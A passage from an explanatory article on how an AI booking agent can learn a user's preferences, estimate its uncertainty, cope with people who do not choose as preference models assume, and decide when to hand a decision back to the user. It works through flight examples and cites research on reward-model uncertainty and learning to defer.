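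where z⁺ and z⁻ describe the chosen and rejected options in each comparison, λ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero, I is the identity matrix, and w is the slope of the logistic curve at the predicted difference. H adds up how much the comparisons have varied in each direction. If every flight in the data left at nine in the morning, H stays small in the direction of departure time, and the model is uncertain about a flight that leaves at six.

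*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out w, the slope of the logistic curve, to save computation. Because w is never more than a quarter, leaving it out treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation is at most half what it should be.

### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian last layer with three methods that estimate uncertainty from the spread of several scores. The first used 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, and the second used eight sets of small adjustments to the language model itself. The third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, and measured how much the score changed. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and some had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* trained the methods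 on three collections of 62,000 to 273,000 text comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings, but on one of the three training sets it did worse than the 20 small networks. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both approaches that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained on preferences.

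Calibration was reasonable for all four methods. Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04. However, the bounds from the 20 small networks became much worse with the largest language model. These figures are for well-tuned models, because the researchers discarded settings with poor calibration when they tuned each method.

*RewardUQ* ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two options don't overlap. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

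CT / (T + 0.2·F) − CF / (F + 0.2·T)

Two models that each get 100 of 110 pairs right can still score differently. If one is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 2 of its wrong ones, it scores 0.33. If the other is confident about 70 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones, it scores 0.52. If an agent acts alone whenever it is confident, the higher-scoring model saves the user 33 more decisions but makes three more mistakes without asking. That is a good trade for seat upgrades, but it might not be for non-refundable tickets.

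*RewardUQ* also doesn't state a confidence level for its intervals. They extend two standard deviations on either side for the 20 small networks and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer. For an exact bell curve, these would be 95% and 38% intervals. The widths therefore depend partly on the researchers' choice of multiple, and *RewardUQ* doesn't establish how often any of the intervals contain the true difference. Its models also learned from many thousands of comparisons, so the results are weak evidence about learning from one person's handful of choices.

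### Tracking uncertainty one answer at a time

A study from September 2026 came closer to learning from one person. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, gave each method only 68 comparisons, of which the first eight were a warm-up. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on the observation that a neural network can often learn a task by moving its parameters in only a few directions. They restricted the network to 200 such directions:

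θ = A·z + θ*

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, θ* for their values after the warm-up, and z for 200 numbers that a fixed matrix A translates into changes to θ. PreferenceEKF represents its uncertainty about z as a bell curve. It updates the curve after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy signals. The filter shifts the centre of the curve in proportion to how surprising the answer was and narrows the curve. The method can then draw any number of networks from the curve and measure how much their predictions differ, without going back to earlier answers.

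Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and a sampling method applied to the last layer. Simulated users compared short clips of simulated robots in 12 tasks, and preferred the clip with the lower reward in roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. When each method selected its own questions, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, the Laplace approximation nearly six hours, and the sampling method 13 hours.

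The main calibration test used three runs on a simulated walking robot. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error in that test, and its Brier score was second best, behind the ensemble's when the ensemble chose its own questions. Across all 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF and the slow sampling method were the best calibrated.

In a separate test with five networks per method, PreferenceEKF assigned the user's actual choices a typical probability of 80%, compared with 60% for the ensemble. With 150 networks, the ensemble reached 69% while PreferenceEKF stayed at 80%, so the ensemble's small size explains only part of the gap. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the other methods overfit the eight warm-up comparisons. That would matter for a travel agent, which may never get more than eight comparisons from a user.

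PreferenceEKF's uncertainty warrants caution because it depends on noise levels that the researchers set by hand, and the method's performance was sensitive to all of them. When the starting curve was too wide and the assumed noise too low, the method overfit after a few answers. Choosing questions by information gain barely helped it compared with random questions, although it helped the ensemble a lot. The tests scored only predictions of single choices. The researchers leave predictions for several choices together, which would distinguish the cautious agent from the confident one, to future work. They also did not measure interval coverage, although they could have, because the simulated users' true utilities were known.

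They also tried the methods on comparisons from many human annotators, but none of the methods fitted these well. A single bell curve can't represent a population in which some people love what others hate. Zhou and Biyik warn that the reduced set of directions might neglect minority preferences, though they didn't test this. The set of 200 could easily omit a direction that matters to only a few users.

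### Asking users how sure they are

An agent can also ask users how confident they are in each choice. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must carry coffee over either a keyboard or a pair of headphones. The owner only slightly prefers that it pass over the headphones, because both items are valuable. A model that records only the choice may treat spilling coffee on headphones as acceptable.

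In this method, the user rates their confidence in each answer on a four-level scale, from "very confident" to "very uncertain". Each level has its own amount of noise in Thurstone's formula, so less confident answers count for less.

People use words like "confident" differently, so the method first calibrates to each user. The user reports a confidence level for each of several pairs drawn from a reference function whose values are known. If one person says "uncertain" for differences that another calls "confident", the method assigns the same word a different noise level for each person. Peng and colleagues report that the method predicted more accurately than three others in three simulated tasks.

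The method also shrinks the model's uncertainty near options the user has compared, and shrinks it more after confident answers. The researchers set the amount of shrinkage by trial and error, so the adjusted uncertainty is no longer a posterior and lacks the guarantee that comes with Bayes' rule.

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on people. Thirteen participants each compared 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Sessions averaged just under 13 minutes. A Gaussian process then predicted each person's choices on four test pairs, and 48 of the 52 predictions (92.3%) were correct.

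This is good evidence that the model learned people's tastes, but it doesn't test calibration, because Zhang and colleagues counted how often the model was right and didn't compare its predicted probabilities with the results. The pairs were also fairly easy. Three of the four included the vibration that the model ranked highest, and the fourth had a large predicted difference. One pair was a repeat with the order swapped.

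Their model used the same noise levels for everyone, from 9.0 for a confidence rating of 1 down to 0.01 for a rating of 5. If one vibration is better by one unit, the model assigns a 54% probability that a user will choose it when they rate their confidence at 1, 72% at 3, and practically 100% at 5, apart from a small allowance for other errors. A participant who presses 5 out of habit will therefore make the model far too certain. The researchers acknowledge that a single scale may not suit everyone. Peng and colleagues' calibration step is a sensible remedy, though it requires more questions.

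Treating low confidence as noise also discards information. Suppose a user pays £100 to save two hours and says it was almost a coin toss. This suggests that an hour is worth about £50 to them, whereas a confident purchase would show only that it is worth more than £50. But a model that raises the noise in response treats the answer as almost uninformative. Matching each confidence level to a typical difference in value between the options, as Peng and colleagues do, recovers some of this information. A better model would treat the confidence rating as evidence about the size of that difference. It would also have to allow for users who are unsure because they don't know what they want, since their uncertainty is weak evidence of how much they value an hour.

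### Networks that imitate Bayes' rule

Some networks learn to approximate the posterior directly. They train on a huge number of artificial datasets drawn from a prior, learning to predict the missing answers, and can then make predictions for a new dataset in a single step. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely such networks match the exact calculation. The study used tables of data, but a network that learns from simulated users' choices works on the same principle.

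The network's error can be divided into three parts. Context error comes from having too little data, and even exact Bayesian inference would have it. Prior error arises when the real task differs from the artificial tasks used in training. Amortisation error is the gap between the network's answer and the exact answer under its own prior, and it is the only part that better training can reduce.

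The test for amortisation error used a prior for which a long sampling run gives nearly exact answers. The networks came very close to these answers, and the remaining gaps appeared mostly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. When training sizes were spread evenly, the network did worse on small datasets, and when they were weighted towards small datasets, it did worse on large ones.

A travel agent may have only two of a user's bookings to learn from. If a developer trains its network on simulated histories of 1 to 1,000 choices, with every length equally likely, only 1% of the histories have ten choices or fewer. The network would get little training on short histories, even though users with short histories are the most common. The developer can easily fix this by generating more short histories.

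Networks that differed only in their random starting point and training data also disagreed, and making the models larger did not remove the disagreement. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks consistently helped. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the average error of several networks always splits into a part that averaging removes and a part that the networks share, and that disagreement reveals only the removable part. For example, if the right answer is 70% and two networks predict 60% and 80%, they disagree and their average is correct. If both predict 80%, they agree, but their average is still 10 points too high.

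Even a perfect network of this kind outputs only the probability of the next choice, and the cautious and confident agents agreed on that probability. To find out how much of its uncertainty is epistemic, an agent can sample a choice from the network's prediction, add it to the user's history, and repeat this for many imaginary bookings. It then repeats the whole process, starting again from the user's real history. If the final predictions for the same two flights differ widely between runs, more information about the user would change the agent's prediction. These calculations assume the trained network is correct, so they don't measure any error in the network itself.

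## What goes wrong when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Bayes' rule compares possible utilities under an assumed choice model. If the user chooses in some other way, the posterior still narrows as choices come in, but it may narrow around a value that doesn't describe the user. In the long run, a wrong choice model is more dangerous than a bad prior, because enough bookings will correct a prior that gave the true value some probability but won't correct the choice model.

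### The user who always takes the middle price

Suppose a user always picks the middle-priced of three flights. An airline offers a slow flight, a second that costs £80 more than the slow one and saves two hours, and a third that costs £200 more than the slow one and saves four. The agent considers the same four values of an hour as before, with equal prior probabilities, and assumes multinomial logit with a noise scale of £40. Under this model, the probability that the user takes the middle flight is 18% if an hour is worth £10, 35% if it is worth £30, 45% if it is worth £50 and 35% if it is worth £70.

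Each time the user takes the middle flight, the agent becomes more confident that an hour is worth £50 to them. The posterior probability of that value is 64% after five choices, 87% after ten and 99% after twenty. If the same user took the middle flight from an airline that charges £40 more to save two hours and £120 more to save four, the agent would be 99% sure after twenty choices that an hour is worth £30. Its estimate reflects the airline's prices rather than how much the user values time.

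The posterior does not show that the model is wrong, because it only compares the four values with each other. Even at £50 an hour, the chance of twenty middle choices in a row is about one in eight million, so all four values explain the data very badly. The agent could check for this, but the check won't detect the problem if the agent also estimates the noise. With a noise scale of £5, a user who values an hour at £50 would take the middle flight 96% of the time, and the chance of twenty in a row would be 49%. The wrong model would then fit well, and the agent would be even more certain.

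The error matters once the options change. Suppose the first airline replaces its slow flight with one that costs £400 more and takes five hours less. The £200 flight is now the middle option, so the user would choose it. The agent instead buys the £80 flight without asking, because it estimates that this flight is £20 better and that asking would gain almost nothing.

An agent that acts on its beliefs affects what data it gets. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses this for Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a random draw from its posterior. Suppose a firm has two candidate models of its customers, and each implies a different best price. If sales at each price support the model behind that price, the firm eventually settles on one model for good, and it may be the wrong one. If sales instead count against the model behind the price, the posterior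 never settles, and the firm can at least see that something is wrong.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If a user picks A over B with odds of 2 to 1 and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1. Real choices need not follow this pattern. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities. For a pair that the user decides one way with probability p, and for which the model predicts q, the distance is

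p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The fit minimises the average of this distance over the pairs in the data, so pairs that appear more often count for more. The closest model can therefore change when different pairs are selected, even if the user would still choose the same way.

For example, suppose a user chooses the shorter of two flights if their prices differ by less than £20, and the cheaper one otherwise. There are three flights: £100 for five hours, £115 for four and £130 for three. The user prefers the £115 flight to the £100 one, the £130 flight to the £115 one, and the £100 flight to the £130 one. These preferences form a cycle, so no utilities can reproduce them.

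An agent that assumes a fixed value of an hour will still find a best fit, which is exactly £15 if the three pairs appear equally often. At that value all three flights are equally good, so the agent predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although the user always makes the same choice from each pair. With a fairly flat prior and a noise scale of £40, the standard deviation of its estimate falls to about £10 after 30 choices and £3 after 300. If the search page mostly showed flights with similar prices, the same user would seem to value time highly.

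Pukdee and colleagues simulated a similar failure. They altered the choice probabilities for 16 options so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, while keeping the closest model the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted utilities, measured against the closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. It fell just as steadily, from 0.24 to 0.10, when the choices followed Bradley–Terry, so checking only whether the utilities had settled would not reveal the mismatch. But the average error in the choice probabilities fell only to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the model was right.

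The fit can even reverse the average preference between two groups of options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a contrived example with four possible answers to a prompt, in two groups of two. Three of the answers form a strong cycle, in which d beats c 94% of the time, c beats b 64% and b beats d 98%. Comparisons between the groups favour the first group on average (in log-odds, weighted by how often a language model gives each answer), yet the best-fitting utilities are higher on average for the second.

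### Rules of thumb

The £20 rule is a heuristic, a shortcut that ignores some of the information. Real people used heuristics in interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted the features in favour of each patient and chose the patient with more.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage model as the remedy. The model first learns a curve for each feature, which can be a straight line, a step or flat. It then adds up the results and turns the difference between the two patients into a choice, for example with the logistic formula. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

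In the two-stage model of one participant's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one. Life years gained from the transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A logistic model with one weight per feature captured neither pattern, but it still predicted 76% of the participant's choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

A traveller may have a similar threshold, such as being home by seven. A linear model would spread the effect over every hour of the day and score arriving at four much higher than arriving at five. The two-stage model can learn the threshold, but only if the bookings include arrivals before and after seven. That model can't represent the £20 rule, because it edits each flight's price separately and the rule depends on the difference between two prices.

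### One user, two kinds of trip

Choices may also depend on something the agent never sees. Suppose an hour is worth £20 to a user on holiday and £150 on a work trip, and 70% of trips are holidays. A direct flight costs £100 more and saves two hours, so it is £60 worse on holidays and £200 better on work trips. The user always chooses correctly, and so takes the direct flight only on the 30% of trips that are for work.

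An agent that doesn't know the purpose of each trip fits a single value to all the bookings. With a noise scale of £40, it becomes certain that an hour is worth about £33, which is wrong for every trip. It treats the work bookings as mistakes and always buys the connecting flight. This costs the user an average of £60 per trip compared with choosing for themselves. Even always buying the direct flight would have been £18 better on average. The agent's choice probabilities for this offer are still perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 30% and observes 30%.

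*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It proves that if every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. Borda count ignores how much the choice matters in each context. In the paper's example, most users of a college advice chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The fitted model therefore ranks that information low, although it matters greatly to the minority who need it.

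They also prove that no method can always recover the average utilities from comparisons alone. The traveller would make the same choices if an hour on work trips were worth only £51, but the connecting flight would then be better on average. The ranking is still correct when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting each option's utility independently and by the same distribution, such as a bell curve.

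Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each option. One version gives option a its own mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and predicts

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

This is close to the version of Thurstone's model in which each item fluctuates by its own amount. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the approach on chatbot answers. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the data given to the model didn't include which criterion each rater had used. The visible features explained 53% of the variation in utility for the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% for the two parts separately, so the method detected that relevant information was missing.

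The next test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the new method did so 32% of the time when it compared average utilities, but only 13% when it compared the bottom 1% of each answer's range of utilities. The benefit came from being cautious about answers with a wide range, not from learning the range alone.

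A wide range would remain even with unlimited data, so it doesn't mean that the agent has too few bookings. But the user could often resolve it by answering one question, such as whether this is a work trip. The method is less suited to the travel agent in another respect, because it treats fluctuations in two flights' value as independent, whereas a work trip makes every short flight more valuable at once.

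### Options that affect each other

The user who always takes the middle price is an extreme case of the compromise effect, a tendency to favour options that lie between others. It is one of several context effects, in which the other options available influence a choice. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example with trips to Paris and London, both including free coffee. At first 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. When a London trip without coffee is added, 40% choose London with coffee. Multinomial logit can't produce this result, because under it a new option can only take choices away from the others.

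Such a reversal doesn't require unstable preferences. In the model that De Peuter and colleagues use, people get only a rough impression of how good each option is. They also compare the options on each feature, such as price or speed, and sometimes make mistakes. They then combine both kinds of evidence and pick the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which is some evidence that London with coffee is a good trip. Calculating the choice probabilities exactly would take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate them.

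They fitted this model, and an extended version in which features also affect each other's weights, to four sets of human choices. The extended version's log-loss was only 1% to 6% lower than Bradley–Terry's, but the inferred utilities differed much more. In one dataset, people had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. The basic model predicted the pairwise judgements about 2% better than Bradley–Terry, but its utilities had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the separate rankings, compared with 0.16 for Bradley–Terry's. This means that the basic model put roughly 81% of the pairs in those rankings in the same order as people did, and Bradley–Terry put roughly 58%.

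Six sets are few, and the researchers found it essential to guide their model with prior assumptions about its noise settings. Still, this is good evidence that two models can predict choices about equally well and yet imply different preferences. In a test on recorded choices from 75 people, the new model also predicted their remaining choices better than Bradley–Terry after every number of questions from one to 25. But it needs a fixed number of options, and a flight search can return any number.

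People may also judge options by something other than what the model assumes. Models that learn from clips of behaviour usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes one clip of a car speeding towards a wall and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because the crash hasn't happened yet, but the researchers expect people to prefer the second. A model that scored each clip by how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones predicted real people's preferences better than one that used total reward. A traveller might likewise reject a dangerously tight connection even after making it once.

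### When the user cannot compare

Sometimes a user cannot rank two options but still has to pick one in a pairwise comparison. For example, a parent may be unable to rank a flight that gets them home for a birthday dinner against one that lets them stay for an important meeting.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how this makes a rational person look noisy. They assume that the person has two utilities, u₁ for family and u₂ for work, and combines them with a weight w that varies a little each time. If w has mean t and standard deviation τ, the probability of choosing x over y is approximately

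Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x in family and work utility. Suppose the weight on family averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the early flight is 100 units better for family and 100 worse for work, its overall advantage is 10 units and the parent takes it 69% of the time. If it is 10 units better on both counts, the overall advantage is the same, but the parent takes it every time. The apparent noise comes entirely from the conflict. An agent that assumes constant noise treats the other 31% of choices as mistakes.

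This affects whether an agent defers. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, an agent with only a point estimate of the user's utility never gains by deferring to a user who makes mistakes, and forced comparisons can make even a consistent user seem to make them. If the user can instead say that two options are incomparable, and the agent learns both of the user's utilities, deferring to a rational user is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every utility. This guarantee is weak, because acting alone may not be dominated either. The argument also assumes that people settle conflicts between their utilities with a randomly varying weight.

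Some evidence suggests that people do feel this kind of conflict. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) studied what happens when one person has several priorities that can't always be traded off. They examined 20 interviews in which each person talked through three kidney decisions. In 18 of them, the person showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort with choosing.

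Flanigan and Si then simulated users with five priorities who had to answer every comparison. When undecided, some users flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed Bradley–Terry throughout, and its errors in the weights reached 14% to 24% of the maximum possible.

| When undecided, the user | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
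|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favours the most similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

Losses are given as a share of the utility at stake. The learned weights usually led to good decisions, but some decisions were very poor.

Letting users report indecision avoided these distortions and also sped up learning. In one setting, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when users had to choose and did so exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Reports of indecision help because they show that the priorities nearly balance or hardly matter. Having users distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a single "cannot compare" button would probably be enough. However, the simulated users reported their indecision accurately, and real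 users may press the button to avoid thinking.

Learning several utilities at once is harder than learning one. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) extend Bradley–Terry to allow "incomparable" as an answer. They prove that no model meeting their requirements keeps the fitting problem convex in the utility difference, so fitting can stop at a worse solution, and more data cannot remove all of the possible error. Benavoli and colleagues give an example in which a Gaussian process recovered two utilities, but it used 100 choices about options with a single feature.

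Some priorities don't show up in comparisons of single cases. Suppose a user mainly wants to visit two sets of grandparents equally often, but slightly prefers one set's city. When choosing between two flights in isolation, the user can't apply the wish for balance, because it depends on the other trips. The agent learns only the slight preference and books the same city every time, which is close to the worst possible plan. Flanigan and Si prove that even unlimited comparisons of single cases can't reveal how much such priorities matter. They suggest asking people to state their priorities first and interpreting their choices in that light, but they haven't tested this.

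### Do simple models predict well enough?

The best argument for keeping a simple model is that richer ones rarely predict much better. Cousins and colleagues compared models on data from two earlier kidney studies, with 15 and 40 participants. Logistic models predicted 90% and 89% of people's choices, and the two-stage model predicted 90% in both. Even for simulated people who followed known heuristics, the gap was only four percentage points (85% to 89%). De Peuter and colleagues found small gains in log-loss, which also support keeping a simple model, as do the average losses in Flanigan and Si's simulations. A travel agent with a dozen bookings also has too little data to estimate thresholds, context effects and a second utility, so a richer model could easily do worse.

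This argument is convincing for routine bookings. It is weaker for deciding when to defer, because that depends on how much better one flight is than another, and the voting districts showed that good predictions don't guarantee good utilities. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare, high-stakes decisions, where the simulated losses reached 39%. A reasonable compromise is to keep the simple model but add the purpose of the trip as a feature and let the user answer "cannot compare". Both changes give the agent information that it could not learn from the choices alone.

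### Which failures the agent can see

With enough choices, the agent's epistemic uncertainty shrinks in all of the following cases, although its model is wrong.

| How the user chooses | What the agent sees | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the middle price | Very consistent choices | A different set of prices |
| Ignores price gaps under £20 | Apparently random choices | Repeating the same pair |
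| Values time more on work trips | Apparent mistakes | Asking about the purpose of the trip |
| Cannot rank the options | Noise when priorities conflict | A "cannot compare" answer |
| Wants balance across trips | Nothing unusual | Asking the user to state priorities |

In the three middle rows, the failures appear as choice noise. The agent tends to ask less when choices are noisy, because the user's answers seem to contain little information. It can instead look for patterns in the noise. If the surprising choices cluster on weekdays, or on flights that pit one priority against another, the user is probably not making random mistakes. The failures in the first and last rows are more dangerous because the choices can fit the model almost perfectly, leaving the agent almost no noise to examine.

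## When is a decision worth handing back to the user?

An agent should let the user decide when the user's choice would improve on the agent's by enough to outweigh the burden of the interruption. The agent can calculate the expected improvement from its posterior over the user's preferences.

### The value of deferring

An agent that acts alone takes the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose that a user who sees both options always picks the better one. The value of deferring is then

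value of deferring = E[ max( u(A), u(B) ) ] − max( E[u(A)], E[u(B)] )

where E is the average over the posterior. The value can't be negative, because the user can always pick what the agent would have picked.

In the worked example, the agent had seen two bookings and considered four possible values for an hour of the user's time. Now a direct flight costs £400 more than the connecting one and saves 10 hours, which works out to £40 an hour.

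| Value of an hour | Probability | Advantage of the direct flight | Gain if the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 17% | −£300 | £300 |
| £30 | 28% | −£100 | £100 |
| £50 | 31% | £100 | £0 |
| £70 | 23% | £300 | £0 |

The direct flight is £21 better on average, so the agent would buy it. The user would choose differently if an hour is worth £10 or £30 to them. Deferring would gain them £300 in the first case, which has probability 0.172, and £100 in the second, which has probability 0.283, so the expected value of deferring is about £80.

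On another trip, a direct flight costs £40 more and saves one hour. The price per hour is the same, so the agent is just as unsure which to choose, with a 45% chance that the connecting flight is better. But the difference in value between the flights is a tenth as large, so deferring is worth only £8. If an interruption costs the user £10, the agent should defer when the direct flight saves ten hours and buy the ticket without asking when it saves one.

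An agent with only a point estimate of £42 an hour would never defer. It would conclude that the direct flight is better on both trips, so it would calculate that deferring has zero value.

The value of deferring also differs between a user who is indifferent and one whose preference is unknown, even though the agent predicts a 50% chance of either choice for both. On the ten-hour trip, deferring is worth nothing if the agent is certain that the user values an hour at £40, but £150 if it thinks £10 and £70 are equally likely.

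These figures are too high if users sometimes pick the worse option. They also leave out any benefit to later bookings from what the agent learns.

### A formula for a normal posterior

Suppose the agent's posterior for the utility difference d between two options is normal, with mean m and standard deviation s. If m is positive, the agent takes the option that looks better and gains m on average. A user who decides takes that option only when d is really positive, and gains

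E[ max(d, 0) ] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

Subtracting m gives the value of deferring. With absolute values, the formula also covers a negative m:

value of deferring = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

Decision analysts call this the value of perfect information. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) traces the formula to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work and applies it to an oil company. The company expects a well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so the well has a 31% chance of losing money. Knowing the well's true value before drilling would be worth $3.96 million.

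Suppose the travel agent estimates that one flight is £100 better than the other. If the standard deviation of that estimate is £200, deferring is worth about £40. If it is £50, deferring is worth only £0.42, because the other flight is rarely better, and when it is, the difference is small.

The formula assumes that the user is risk-neutral. In Bickel's example, a moderately cautious company would pay $4.90 million for perfect information, because it would otherwise drill and risk a large loss. But if the risky option looks no better than the safe one, caution never makes the information more valuable. A travel agent should therefore be more willing to defer when it is about to choose a risky option for the user than when it is about to choose a safe one.

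### What overconfidence costs

An overconfident agent keeps decisions that it should hand back. If the true standard deviation is £200 but the agent's posterior has £50, it calculates that deferring is worth £0.42 and books the flight. The user loses £30, which is the £40 that deferring was worth less the £10 saved by not being interrupted. An underconfident agent hands back decisions that it should make itself.

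| Apparent advantage | True standard deviation | Agent's standard deviation | What the agent does | Average loss to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £200 | £50 | Acts | £30 |
| £100 | £50 | £200 | Defers | £10 |
| £1,000 | £2,000 | £500 | Acts | £386 |
| £1,000 | £500 | £2,000 | Defers | £6 |

The loss from a needless question is limited to the interruption, but the loss from wrongly acting alone grows with the stakes. Overconfidence is therefore far more dangerous for a single large decision. The harm from underconfidence adds up over many small ones. An agent that needlessly asks about twenty small choices on every trip wastes almost £200 of the user's time.

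Small errors in the calculation hardly matter. Suppose interrupting the user costs £10 and deferring is worth £8. If the agent estimates that deferring is worth £12, it interrupts the user and wastes only £2. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves a similar result for a model that can pass difficult cases to a second one. The harm from each departure from the best rule grows with the gap between the two models' error rates, so mistakes do little harm when the gap is small.

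### Confidence thresholds

A fixed confidence threshold can't be right for both of the trips above, because the agent is 55% confident in each case that the direct flight is better, so it would defer on both or on neither.

The confidence level below which an agent should defer depends on the stakes. With a normal posterior and an interruption cost of £10, this threshold is 69% if the standard deviation is £50, about 90% if it is £200, and about 98.6% if it is £2,000. If the standard deviation is under £25, the agent should never defer, even when it has no idea which option is better.

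The threshold also depends on the penalty for interrupting the user. In a guessing game that Dong and colleagues used to compare methods, the best fixed threshold was 90% when the penalty per question was small and 50% when it was ten times as large.

Thresholds work well if the agent recalculates them for each decision. Horvitz did this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with an email, then chose between doing nothing, asking and opening the calendar. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the thresholds are where the lines cross.

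Changing any of the utilities moves the thresholds. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut should need more confidence to act. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should need less. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The statistician's version of this problem is classification with a reject option, in which a model can decline to label a difficult case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, gives the standard set-up, with one cost for an error and a smaller one for a rejection. If correct answers cost nothing, the best policy is Chow's rule, which rejects a case when

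probability of being right < 1 − (cost of rejection) / (cost of an error)

If a wrong ticket always costs the user £200 and an interruption costs £10, the agent should defer when it is less than 95% confident. When all mistakes are equally bad, Chow's rule therefore gives the same answer as calculating the value of deferring.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model only needs to put the probability on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

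A travel agent must apply the rule to the chance that a flight is better for the user. If it used the probability that the user would choose the flight instead, it would keep interrupting an indifferent user.

Chow's rule takes the penalty for a rejection as given. Learning to defer instead estimates how good the human's answer would be, using past cases that record both the right answer and the human's. According to *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023), the best rule is to defer when the human is more likely to be right than the model. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a convex training loss whose minimum produces the same decisions as this rule, so a flexible enough model with enough data should learn the rule.

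*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states the deferral rule for several experts. The model passes a case to the expert most likely to be right, provided that expert is more likely to be right than the model. An agent that books business trips could use this rule to send questions about expense rules to the travel office and questions about comfort to the traveller.

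Learning to defer adds little for one person's preferences. If the user's choice is correct by definition, the rule hands back every decision unless it includes a penalty for interrupting. With that penalty, it becomes Chow's rule again. Learning to defer also needs far more past cases than one traveller provides. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that it struggles when new cases differ from the training data. They use epistemic uncertainty to switch between deferral policies, which worked better than existing methods in fraud detection. The same problem arises when a traveller has just had a child, because their old bookings are a poor guide to what they want now.

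### Prediction sets

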